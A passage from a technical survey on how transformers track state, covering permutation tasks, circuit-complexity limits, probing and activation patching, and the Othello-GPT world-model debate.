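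The details agree less well. Seven layers are enough to scan 100 updates, yet the best seven-layer network scored only 33% on all permutations of five objects. The score is an average over positions, so a network that tracked the first 32 updates perfectly and then guessed would also score about 33%. The even permutations of five objects took fewer layers than those of four, although only the four-object permutations form a solvable group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the labels in the five-object task carry more information.

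Training was also unstable. When the task was to track three independent parities, the best of 20 networks scored 100% with nine layers but only 81% with sixteen. The deeper network could represent anything the shallower one could, so the drop must have come from training.

On parity strings with unusual numbers of ones, the transformers lost more accuracy when the count was low than when it was high. They had been trained on strings of 40 fair bits, with a label after each bit. Low counts are common near the start of such a string but rare near its end, so the networks may have learned to associate them only with early positions. Shifting the position labels at random during training improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation. It also improved accuracy on longer strings, of up to 128 bits, though accuracy remained imperfect.

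### Why five objects are different

Permutations of three or four objects break down into counters. The 24 permutations of four objects need one counter modulo 3 and three modulo 2 (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24). For five objects, the first counter gives the parity and leaves the 60 even permutations. These form a simple group, which can't be broken down further and isn't a counter.

Whether some other method could track five objects with a fixed number of layers is a question about two classes of circuit. Both allow a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length:

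- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate may take any number of inputs, including gates that output the majority value.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each AND or OR gate takes only a few inputs and the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers expect NC¹ to be larger, but nobody has proved it.

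Tracking permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning that it belongs to the class and that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. David Barrington's proof from 1986 uses permutations to imitate logic gates. An AND gate performs two permutations x and y, then the inverse of x, then the inverse of y. If x or y leaves everything in place, the other cancels with its inverse and the objects end up where they started. If neither does, and x and y are suitably chosen, the objects end up somewhere else. With five objects, the outcome can serve as the x or y of another gate, so the gates can be nested to any depth. In a solvable group, enough nesting leaves everything in place whatever the inputs are.

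Each AND gate makes the sequence about four times as long. A circuit of depth log₂ n therefore becomes a sequence of about 4^(log₂ n) = n² permutations, which is still polynomial.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended this result to precision far beyond practical use. If such a transformer could track five objects at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. A fixed-depth solution for all lengths is therefore unlikely to exist.

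This limit doesn't rule out exact answers up to a particular length. A scan with 16 layers, for example, covers 65,536 updates. The circuit argument therefore doesn't explain why a transformer fails on a hundred swaps. The transformer may have too few layers, or it may not have learned the solution.

The limit also assumes that the network answers in a single pass. Writing out intermediate results gives it more sequential steps, but Abbe and colleagues show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the length of this written record grows only logarithmically with the input length.

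### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts all finite state-tracking tasks into four levels by their Krohn–Rhodes parts. Each level includes the ones above it in the table. "Soluble" means the same as "solvable".

| Level | Everyday example | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | A fuse, which stays blown once it has blown | One-way switches |
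| Aperiodic | A whiteboard with the soup of the day, where the latest entry replaces the old one | Flip-flops |
| Soluble | A clock hand that someone moves forward by a number of hours | Flip-flops and counters modulo a prime |
| General | Five dinner guests who keep swapping seats | Any finite simple groups, along with flip-flops |

The paper then proves which levels an idealised transformer can handle. The transformer uses averaging hard attention, in which each position gives equal weight to all the positions that tie for the highest score and ignores the rest. Its numbers have logarithmic precision, enough to store a position or a count. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a single transformer of this kind can solve a finite state-tracking task at every length exactly when the task is soluble. Liu and colleagues' fixed-depth result allowed a different network for each length.

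The proof builds each part separately and stacks them. A flip-flop takes one layer, which attends to all the writes and uses a small bonus for later positions to select the last one. A counter modulo a prime takes eight layers, which count how often each input value has occurred, reduce each count to its remainder, and combine the remainders. The three cups need two counters, and so 16 layers. The construction uses fewer layers than a scan only on inputs of more than 65,536 updates.

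Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position, and they store numbers with a fixed number of bits. Under one standard model of such arithmetic, they can solve only the r-trivial tasks at every length. With more precision inside the attention calculation, they can solve some of the aperiodic tasks but not all. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) says that transformers may be unable to implement the flip-flop part, so it breaks that part down into weaker ones. The flip-flop is easy for the idealised transformer because its numbers become more precise as the input grows, so the bonus for later positions never becomes too small to have an effect.

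Rounding can also add abilities. The hierarchy paper studies Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model with a matrix as its memory. When its updates can reverse the sign of stored values, it can solve all four levels with a fixed number of bits. An earlier proof showed that linear recurrent models cannot compute parity if their updates cannot reverse signs, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The new paper gives an update that, after rounding to the nearest 1/25, turns the pair (9/25, 8/25) into (10/25, 7/25) and back. The memory alternates between these two values, so it keeps track of odd and even. What an architecture can compute therefore depends on the arithmetic as well as the layers.

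### A solution that exists may still be hard to learn

None of these theorems covers training. Mozer and colleagues note that the results on logarithmic depth show that the solution can be constructed, but not that a network would learn it. Even with the right architecture, training has to exclude many wrong rules. With six states and three kinds of swap, there are 6¹⁸, or about 100 trillion, possible tables of next states.

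Liu and colleagues separated the two issues by hiding some of the labels. This doesn't change what a transformer can compute, but its accuracy on permutations of five objects fell as the labels became sparser, while an LSTM's did not. The gap also appears at easier levels of the hierarchy. Transformers trained on its benchmark, StateBench, failed to generalise fully even on r-trivial tasks.

Gradient-based training produced accurate networks for all 19 semiautomata, even though finding a decomposition into simple parts is related to PSPACE-hard problems. No efficient method is likely to solve every case of such problems, and Liu and colleagues leave open why training succeeded.

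The theorems also don't determine which exact method a network will learn when several are available. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts, such as chains of counters, over step-by-step tracking or a scan. The choice affects how a network fails. On unusual inputs, a network that counts will reach totals it rarely saw in training, whereas a scan over three cups only ever combines the same six permutations. Liu and colleagues suggest that constructions of this kind may help make shortcuts more robust.

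## How do probing and patching show which algorithm a network learned?

Two networks can reach the same correct answers in different ways, so researchers also have to examine a network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Probing tests what information these numbers contain, and patching tests which of them affect the answer. Li and colleagues used both methods on transformers trained to track permutations and found evidence of two algorithms, one of which relies on permutation parity.

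### Training a probe

To find out whether a layer contains the parity of the cups' arrangement, a researcher runs the trained network on several thousand sequences and saves the layer's activations at the last position. The researcher labels each saved vector with the true parity, even or odd, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, keeping the network's own weights fixed. A linear probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the larger sum. The researcher then tests the classifier on sequences not used to train it. If a linear probe does much better than chance, the layer contains the parity in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

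A probe can also do well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), therefore compare it with a probe of the same kind trained on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If both accuracies are 95%, the layer may contain nothing specific to the real labels.

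Suppose a late layer represents each of the six arrangements of the three cups by a separate direction. A linear probe can then learn to call any three arrangements "even" and the other three "odd", so it learns a random labelling as easily as the true parity. We learn little from the probe's success on parity, because the layer already contains the whole arrangement. We learn more if a probe can read the parity in an earlier layer, where it can't yet read the arrangement.

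A control should also cover other clues that the probe could use, such as position in the sequence. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an intermediate state into another run of a language model will lead to the right answer, which happens more often for states early in a chain. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position is the only clue left. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

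A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. A layer could, for example, place the six arrangements at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd ones alternating. A linear probe can pick out each corner, because each lies furthest in its own direction, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones. In *PermuFormer* (2026), parity seemed to be missing at first. Probes could read the number of inversions in a permutation (pairs of objects in reversed order) from the start but the parity only later, although parity is just whether that number is even or odd.

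### Overwriting activations

A probe doesn't change the network's calculation, so it can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another. The method is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

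*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations were enough to change it. If it doesn't, the relevant information was somewhere else.

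Li and colleagues measure how far the answer moves. They call the original input clean and an altered version corrupted. In each run, they compare the probabilities of the two answers:

LD = ln p(clean answer) − ln p(corrupted answer)

They then compare the patched run with the other two:

restoration = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted one. A patch that raises LD from −6 to 6 has a restoration of 1, and one that raises it only to 0 has a restoration of 0.5.

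A probe can rely on activations that matter much less to the network. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to classify statements as true or false. They split the activations into simpler features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally large groups of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

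### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for both the three-object and the five-object problem. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their networks started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further to give the correct state after every permutation.

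They then considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm computes one more state in each layer, working from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm computes every state within a fixed number of layers. It can work at every length for three objects, but probably not for five.
- The associative algorithm is the scan described earlier, which doubles the number of permutations it has combined in each layer.
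- The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity at every position in a few early layers and uses a scan to find the rest of the state.

To tell these apart, the researchers used prefix patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the network on the changed sequence, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the first k positions with those from the original sequence. The smallest k that restores the original answer shows how far along the sequence information about the first permutation has moved by that layer.

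In the clean run, the eight permutations in the earlier scan table turn ABC into CBA. In the corrupted run, the first permutation is 132 instead of 213, and the final row is BAC. After round 2 of the scan, position 4 holds the combined effect of the first four permutations, which is 213 in the clean run and 132 in the corrupted run. In round 3, position 8 combines this with the 231 it already holds. Replacing 132 with 213 at position 4 after round 2 of the corrupted run therefore restores CBA. Replacing only the values at the first three positions at that point has no effect, because position 8 no longer depends on them.

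The clean prefix needed to restore the answer is 1 position long at the start of a scan, then 2, 4 and 8 after successive rounds. In the sequential algorithm, the lengths would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the expected results for all four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Positions where a probe can read the state | Parity probe | Clean prefix needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more per layer | Improves with the state probe or stays flat | One position longer per layer |
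| Parallel | All, after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Short at first, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Twice as many per layer | Improves with the state probe or stays flat | Twice as long per layer |
| Parity-associative | Twice as many per layer | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Depends on whether the corruption changes the parity |

A 12-layer network using the sequential algorithm could cover only about a dozen of the 100 positions. If the network runs a scan instead, a state probe should improve slowly in the early layers and then very quickly, working at all 100 positions by the seventh layer.

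### Combining parity with a scan

The parity of the final state follows from a sum. Let ε be 0 for an even permutation and 1 for an odd one. For a sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads to the state s,

ε(s) = ε(a₁) + ε(a₂) + … + ε(aₙ) (mod 2)

The order of the permutations doesn't affect the parity of the result, so the network can find the parity by counting the odd permutations, without following any of the objects. Five of the eight permutations in the example are odd (213, 132, 321, 213 and 213), so the final arrangement must also be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA.

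Parity halves the number of possible states, from 120 to 60 with five objects. This provides one bit of information, out of about 2.6 bits needed for three objects and 6.9 for five, so with five objects the network still needs most of the information. Parity is always correct, so whether the whole method is an exact shortcut or a heuristic depends on how the network finds the remaining information.

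Li and colleagues looked at how the networks represented the rest. For three objects, the activations in the last layers formed a triangular prism, with one arrangement at each corner. The even arrangements formed one triangular face and the odd ones the other, with each even arrangement directly opposite an odd one. The pairs differed between networks. One possible pairing is ABC with BAC, BCA with ACB, and CAB with CBA, where both arrangements in each pair have cup C in the same place. If the network has computed that C is on the left and the parity is odd, the answer must be CBA.

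However, a scan can't combine stretches of permutations using only the location of C. Suppose one stretch moves C from the right to the left, and the network has stored only that the next stretch leaves the right-hand cup in place. The next stretch could be 123, which leaves C on the left, or 213, which moves it to the middle. The network also needs the parity of that stretch to decide between them. Zhang and Li prove more generally that a summary of the state can be combined across arbitrary stretches only if its classes form a group of their own, as even and odd do.

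Li and colleagues leave this part of the algorithm unspecified because different networks seemed to represent the remaining information differently. They also describe the mechanism as brittle and say it may rely on heuristics or memorisation. For five objects, their plot showed four clusters that mostly reflected the location of the first object. Knowing the cluster and the parity still leaves at least 12 possible arrangements, so the plotted directions can't contain the whole state.

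### What the trained networks did

The patching results fell into two groups, which matched the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Both groups appeared even among networks that differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the sequential or fully parallel algorithms.

The probing results matched the patching results. In both kinds of network, the state probe improved roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative networks, a probe could read the parity in early layers, well before it could read the state. For three objects, the state probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third from around the second layer, as expected if only the parity was available. In the associative networks, a linear probe could read the parity only in the last layer or not at all. This comparison is also a partial control,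 because a probe that could compute parity by itself should have succeeded on both kinds of network.

The most informative patches came from corruptions that changed the parity. Suppose the first permutation in the example is 312 instead of 213. The final row is then ABC, which is even, while the clean answer CBA is odd. In a parity-associative network, the last position has already received the corrupted parity by the middle layers. The network can still use clean activations at earlier positions to place C on the left, so the patched answer should be CAB, which matches neither the clean nor the corrupted run. Li and colleagues confirmed that patches in this region led specifically to answers with the wrong parity.

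When the corruption preserved parity, both groups showed the doubling pattern of a scan. An experiment that used only these corruptions would not have distinguished the two algorithms.

Attention patterns supplied further evidence. Li and colleagues scored each attention head by how often, across different sequence lengths, it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest scores in parity-associative networks were 90% for three objects and 84% for five, compared with 3% and 6% in associative networks. Attention in the associative networks instead formed a tree, in which later layers connected positions that were further apart. The tree had extra and crossing links, possibly because the network was running several overlapping scans.

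### Why one algorithm rather than the other?

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, using up to 12 orderings of the training data. Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, but the type of model and its earlier training had a large effect. The table shows the results for three objects.

| Earlier training | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Roughly even split | Mostly parity-associative |
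| Ordinary text | Roughly even split | Mostly associative |
| Documents with topics | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

The documents with topics used the six permutations as their only words. Each document mixed four topics that favoured different permutations, and the network had to predict the next permutation. It isn't obvious why this would discourage the use of parity, but the effect also appeared with a different set of topics. Training on random documents of the same length didn't change how often each algorithm appeared, so the extra training alone can't explain the effect.

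Training on parity had the opposite effect. Even Pythia models already trained on ordinary text, which would otherwise have tended towards the associative algorithm, learned the parity-associative one.

The two algorithms also developed differently during training. Networks that learned the parity-associative algorithm first learned the parity at all 100 positions, and only then learned to give the exact state for longer sequences. For five objects, learning parity alone lowers the loss at each position from ln 120 (4.79) to ln 60 (4.09), so training favors it even before the network can compute the state. In associative networks, parity and state accuracy improved together. These networks tended to learn faster and reach a lower final loss.

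Associative networks also tended to do better on long sequences. Li and colleagues recorded the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for parity and the exact state, while in parity-associative networks it was longer for parity. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li attributes the weaker performance of parity-associative networks to an over-reliance on heuristics.

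Some of the parity-associative algorithm's weakness may come from losing information that the scan needs, not just from using parity. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a loss term that encouraged an early layer to represent either the parity alone or both the parity and the original permutation. Both versions led to the parity-associative algorithm, but networks trained to keep the permutation as well usually generalised better.

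Training on short sequences first didn't reliably stop networks from using parity. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. The networks diverged between lengths 25 and 50, when only the associative ones could extend what they had learned.

To compare training methods, Li and colleagues classified these networks by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of probing and patching every finished network. The proportions are therefore correct only if this early pattern reliably indicates the final algorithm.

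### Could another algorithm leave the same signature?

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient". A network could run a scan on complete permutations and also compute the parity in an early layer without using it. Probes would then give the results expected from the parity-associative algorithm. Patches that change the parity would reveal the difference, because the unused parity couldn't affect the answer. Patching would be less useful for distinguishing one kind of scan from another, since several ways of grouping the permutations produce the same doubling pattern.

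The choice of probe labels also limits what researchers can find. A parity probe would reveal nothing about Zhang and Li's networks for the even permutations of four objects, because these permutations all have the same parity. Linear probes could read which of the three classes the state belonged to, but were near chance on the exact state within that class. To avoid choosing the classes in advance, Zhang and Li grouped states for which the networks gave similar outputs. In nine permutation-like tasks, the groups matched the classes that a rule ignoring input order can distinguish. Parity is the coarse feature for three or five objects, but other tasks have different coarse features.

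Patching results can be misleading because patching can create combinations of activations that never occur in an ordinary run. With a clean prefix of three positions, for example, position 3 reflects the clean first permutation while position 4 still reflects the corrupted one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched activations often differ from natural ones. It also constructed cases in which patched activations triggered hidden pathways and still produced the result that the hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common such pathways are. The wrong-parity answers in the permutation networks are still fairly strong evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a general disturbance to produce that error.

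A patch provides stronger evidence if the network keeps updating the copied state correctly as it reads later inputs. Zhang and Li tested this on recurrent networks that were learning the even permutations of five objects. Partway through training, the networks could locate two of the objects but couldn't distinguish the three remaining arrangements of the others. Zhang and Li found a few directions in the memory that held this partial state and copied their values from one sequence into another. As the network continued through the second sequence, 90.0% to 99.9% of its predictions over the next 50 positions matched the copied partial state, correctly updated by each new input. Copying all the other directions instead usually left the second sequence's own partial state in place.

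He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the network from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false, under the best mix of the available experiments. To keep the probability of a false claim below α, any procedure that is sure to establish a true one needs an average of at least

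ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is about 300. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. Patches that preserve the parity are an example, because the idealised associative and parity-associative algorithms respond to them in the same way.

He and colleagues also show that very small networks with identical accuracy can differ internally. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to compute the parity of six bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied sets of hidden units from one run to another and checked whether the output followed the copied parity. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. All 30 networks carried the parity forward, so they differed in where they stored it, but not necessarily in which algorithm they used.

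Sorting shows a clearer difference in method. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of a fixed length, usually 16 numbers. Removing the second attention layer either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it to almost zero, depending on the network's starting weights. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists. The others also failed on shuffled lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones, but such lists were so rare in training that the measured accuracy was still perfect. When the task was to find the smallest number, however, the networks that used only one attention layer did better on longer lists, so a simpler mechanism is not always less reliable.

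Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its elements. They made 100 variants of each transformer and compared the variants' activations using a score that is near 1 when networks share an algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The same approach could test whether prefix patching distinguishes an associative scan from other algorithms with similar patterns.

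### When a readable shortcut affects the answer

Using patching to test for every possible shortcut can take a lot of work, so Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked for a warning sign of shortcut reliance that needs only probes. Singh trained small Llama and Gemma models to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one version, most negative training sentences were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. In another, most positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and most negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh trained one probe for the sentiment and another for the cue (capitalization or speaker label), and measured the angle between the two probes' directions.

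When 99% of the training sentences had the capitalisation cue, accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, down from over 90% without the cue. The probe directions for the cue and the task overlapped noticeably. With the speaker cue, the two directions were almost at right angles, and Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary sentences, although a probe could easily read the cue. Singh concludes that a readable shortcut does more harm when its direction overlaps with the task direction.

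The results for Llama are less clear. The speaker cue opened a gap of about 30 percentage points between sentences with and without it. This was twice the gap for a third shortcut, the number of words two sentences share, even though the directions for that shortcut overlapped more. All the runs also used the same random seed. In the permutation networks, Li and colleagues found parity at right angles to the rest of the state, although the networks needed both to find the answer. Finding a small overlap between directions therefore can't replace intervening on the shortcut itself.

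## Does a decodable board position mean that the network tracks the board?

Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers have read the board position from its activations and changed its moves by overwriting that position in the activations. This is unusually good evidence from probes and interventions, but researchers still disagree about what it proves.

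### Why Othello is a state-tracking task

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one row, column or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The table shows two moves on a row of six squares (W is white, B is black and a dot is an empty square).

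| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | W B W W · · |
| Black plays on the fifth square | W B B B B · |
| White plays on the sixth square | W W W W W W |

The disc on the third square turns black and then white again, although neither player placed a disc there. Working out its colour requires knowing the state of the rest of the line at each move.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes games of this kind with a starting board, an update rule and a validation rule. The update rule gives the new board after each move, so it corresponds to δ in a semiautomaton. The validation rule gives the legal moves on a board. Othello-GPT's training rewards only correct predictions of the next move, so the colour of a disc matters only if it helps determine which moves are legal.

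Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. (Kenneth Li led this work, not Belinda Li of the permutation study.) On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

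A game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it can't use one layer per move. The general scan described earlier wouldn't help either, because it stores a list with one entry for every possible state. Each of the 64 squares has three possibilities, so the list could have up to 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) entries. The network must therefore use either a much more compact exact method or an approximate one.

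### Reading and overwriting the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Their error rate on an untrained network was about 25%, so they were not simply computing the board from the moves.

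To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors any illegal moves in the list and any legal moves missing from it. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

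They also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game could produce. The network's move predictions then averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, but it still predicted moves that were legal on it.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the nonlinear probes unnecessary by changing the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes on the same network then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

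The difference arises because the players take turns. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A black disc then has a positive value when Black is to move and a negative value when White is. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse this value on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The poor results in 2022 were therefore due to the choice of labels, and the network did represent the board.

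The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method. They also found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc made the network's moves mostly fit a board on which the disc hadn't flipped.

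These edits are good evidence that the network chooses its moves using an internal board. They are much weaker evidence about how it computes that board, because the researchers supplied the edited board themselves. In *MetaOthello*'s terms, the researchers tested the validation rule and largely bypassed the update rule.

### A rule for one column

A 2024 interim report on Othello-GPT examined how the network finds the board. It proposed that the network combines many decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. One of its examples concerns the square A4 and the three squares below it, B4, C4 and D4 (letters stand for rows and numbers for columns):

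*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

"Theirs" here means the same as "yours" above. A player who traps discs below A4 captures them, so they then belong to the opponent of the player who moves next. The rule leaves out most of the conditions for a capture, such as whether the line ends in a disc of the right colour, so it can also apply when no capture has changed the colour of these discs.

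*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces this rule to a neuron in the second layer, L1N421 (the layers are numbered from zero). Each neuron adds to the network's activations, so a researcher can calculate how far it pushes them along the probe's "mine" direction. In the first example, the network had not clearly classified C4 after the first layer, but correctly classified it as "theirs" after the second. L1N421 provided about 37% of this change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from signals that a player had just played A4. The rule therefore explains between 20% and 25% of the change. Two other neurons, which also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs", provided another 30%.

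The case study then checked 50 games. When a player took A4, L1N421 fired in 44 of them. The other six were the only games in which B4 or C4 was still empty at that point. An earlier neuron, L0N377, suppresses L1N421 when B4 is empty. Attention heads in the first layer distinguish these cases by carrying forward the information that a player has already used B4.

In seven of the 44 games in which L1N421 fired, the correct label for B4 or C4 was "mine". The neuron pushed the network away from that label, and the network took longer to classify these squares correctly, though it always did so by the fifth layer. The neuron's rule is a heuristic, but the network's final board could still be exact if other rules correct every mistake.

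The case study measured L1N421's contribution but didn't test what happens when the neuron is switched off, or ablated. The ablation evidence is from other neurons. Many neurons in the later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end. When the interim report's researchers ablated such neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while other moves changed by 0.03%. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so these neurons seem to suppress it.

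The 1.5% effect is small, perhaps because several neurons respond to the same pattern. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, therefore ablated all the neurons they had matched to a pattern. To find them, they fitted each neuron with a short decision tree that predicts its activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

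For each move, Singh and colleagues compared positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal with positions where a different line did. For moves outside the middle 4×4 squares, ablating the neurons cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in the other 66% of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of finding legal moves.

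### Two readings of the same network

According to the world-model reading, a network has a model of the board if it contains a representation of the board that controls its moves, regardless of how it computes that representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) both treat Othello-GPT as an example of a network that has learned such a model.

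The edits to impossible boards are the best evidence for this reading, because a network that had only learned which moves usually follow which probably wouldn't pick legal moves on such boards. Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions for each square and trained new linear probes on what was left. The new probes did no better than guessing among the three labels, so it is unlikely that the original probes had found a copy of the board that the network doesn't use while it relied on another linear copy. A nonlinear copy could remain.

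Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board. They describe this as considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than before. It does strengthen the case that the result is not peculiar to one network, but we can't tell from it whether each network's board is correct in every position.

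According to the local-rules reading, the network's board is an approximation built from many rules, and it will be wrong in positions that the rules don't cover. Besides the neurons described above, the interim report cites the fact that a square's classification often switches back and forth from one layer to the next, as one would expect if some rules were correcting others. The report also describes neurons that respond mainly to the move number. These could help the network predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

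The local-rules reading also predicts that errors will cluster in certain positions. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes became less accurate near the end of the game. From about move 30, the network increasingly got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. This was still true when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the discs needed to make the moves legal.

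Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use a simpler method late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Checking whether a square is empty then usually gives the right answer, and it doesn't require the colour of any disc. However, the network still used the board at this stage. When they edited the board after move 30, the network's moves fitted the new board, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may therefore use both methods at once.

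The network's own errors follow a less clear pattern. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total grew during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58, so about one in 14 moves sampled from the network's predictions at that point would be illegal. The 0.01% error rate reported in 2022 is much lower because it counts only the move the network rates most probable.

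*othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication, found that the move its network rated most likely was always legal for the first 11 moves and at the last one. It was illegal most often at move 27, where the error rate was 1.4%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other result, because late in the game a network can easily rank a legal move first while still giving some probability to illegal ones. But neither analysis traced the errors to missing or faulty rules, so the timing of the errors doesn't settle the dispute.

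The interim report tentatively concluded that the network uses only a collection of independent heuristics, but could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside them.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested a more specific version of the local-rules reading, in which individual neurons determine which discs a move flips. Maar matched neurons to flipping rules. For each move, he kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all the others in the layer with their averages. If the kept neurons determined the flips, the decoded flips should have stayed mostly the same. In most layers, the result was no better than when he replaced every neuron. Maar calls this mild evidence against the theory and adds that his code may have contained a bug.

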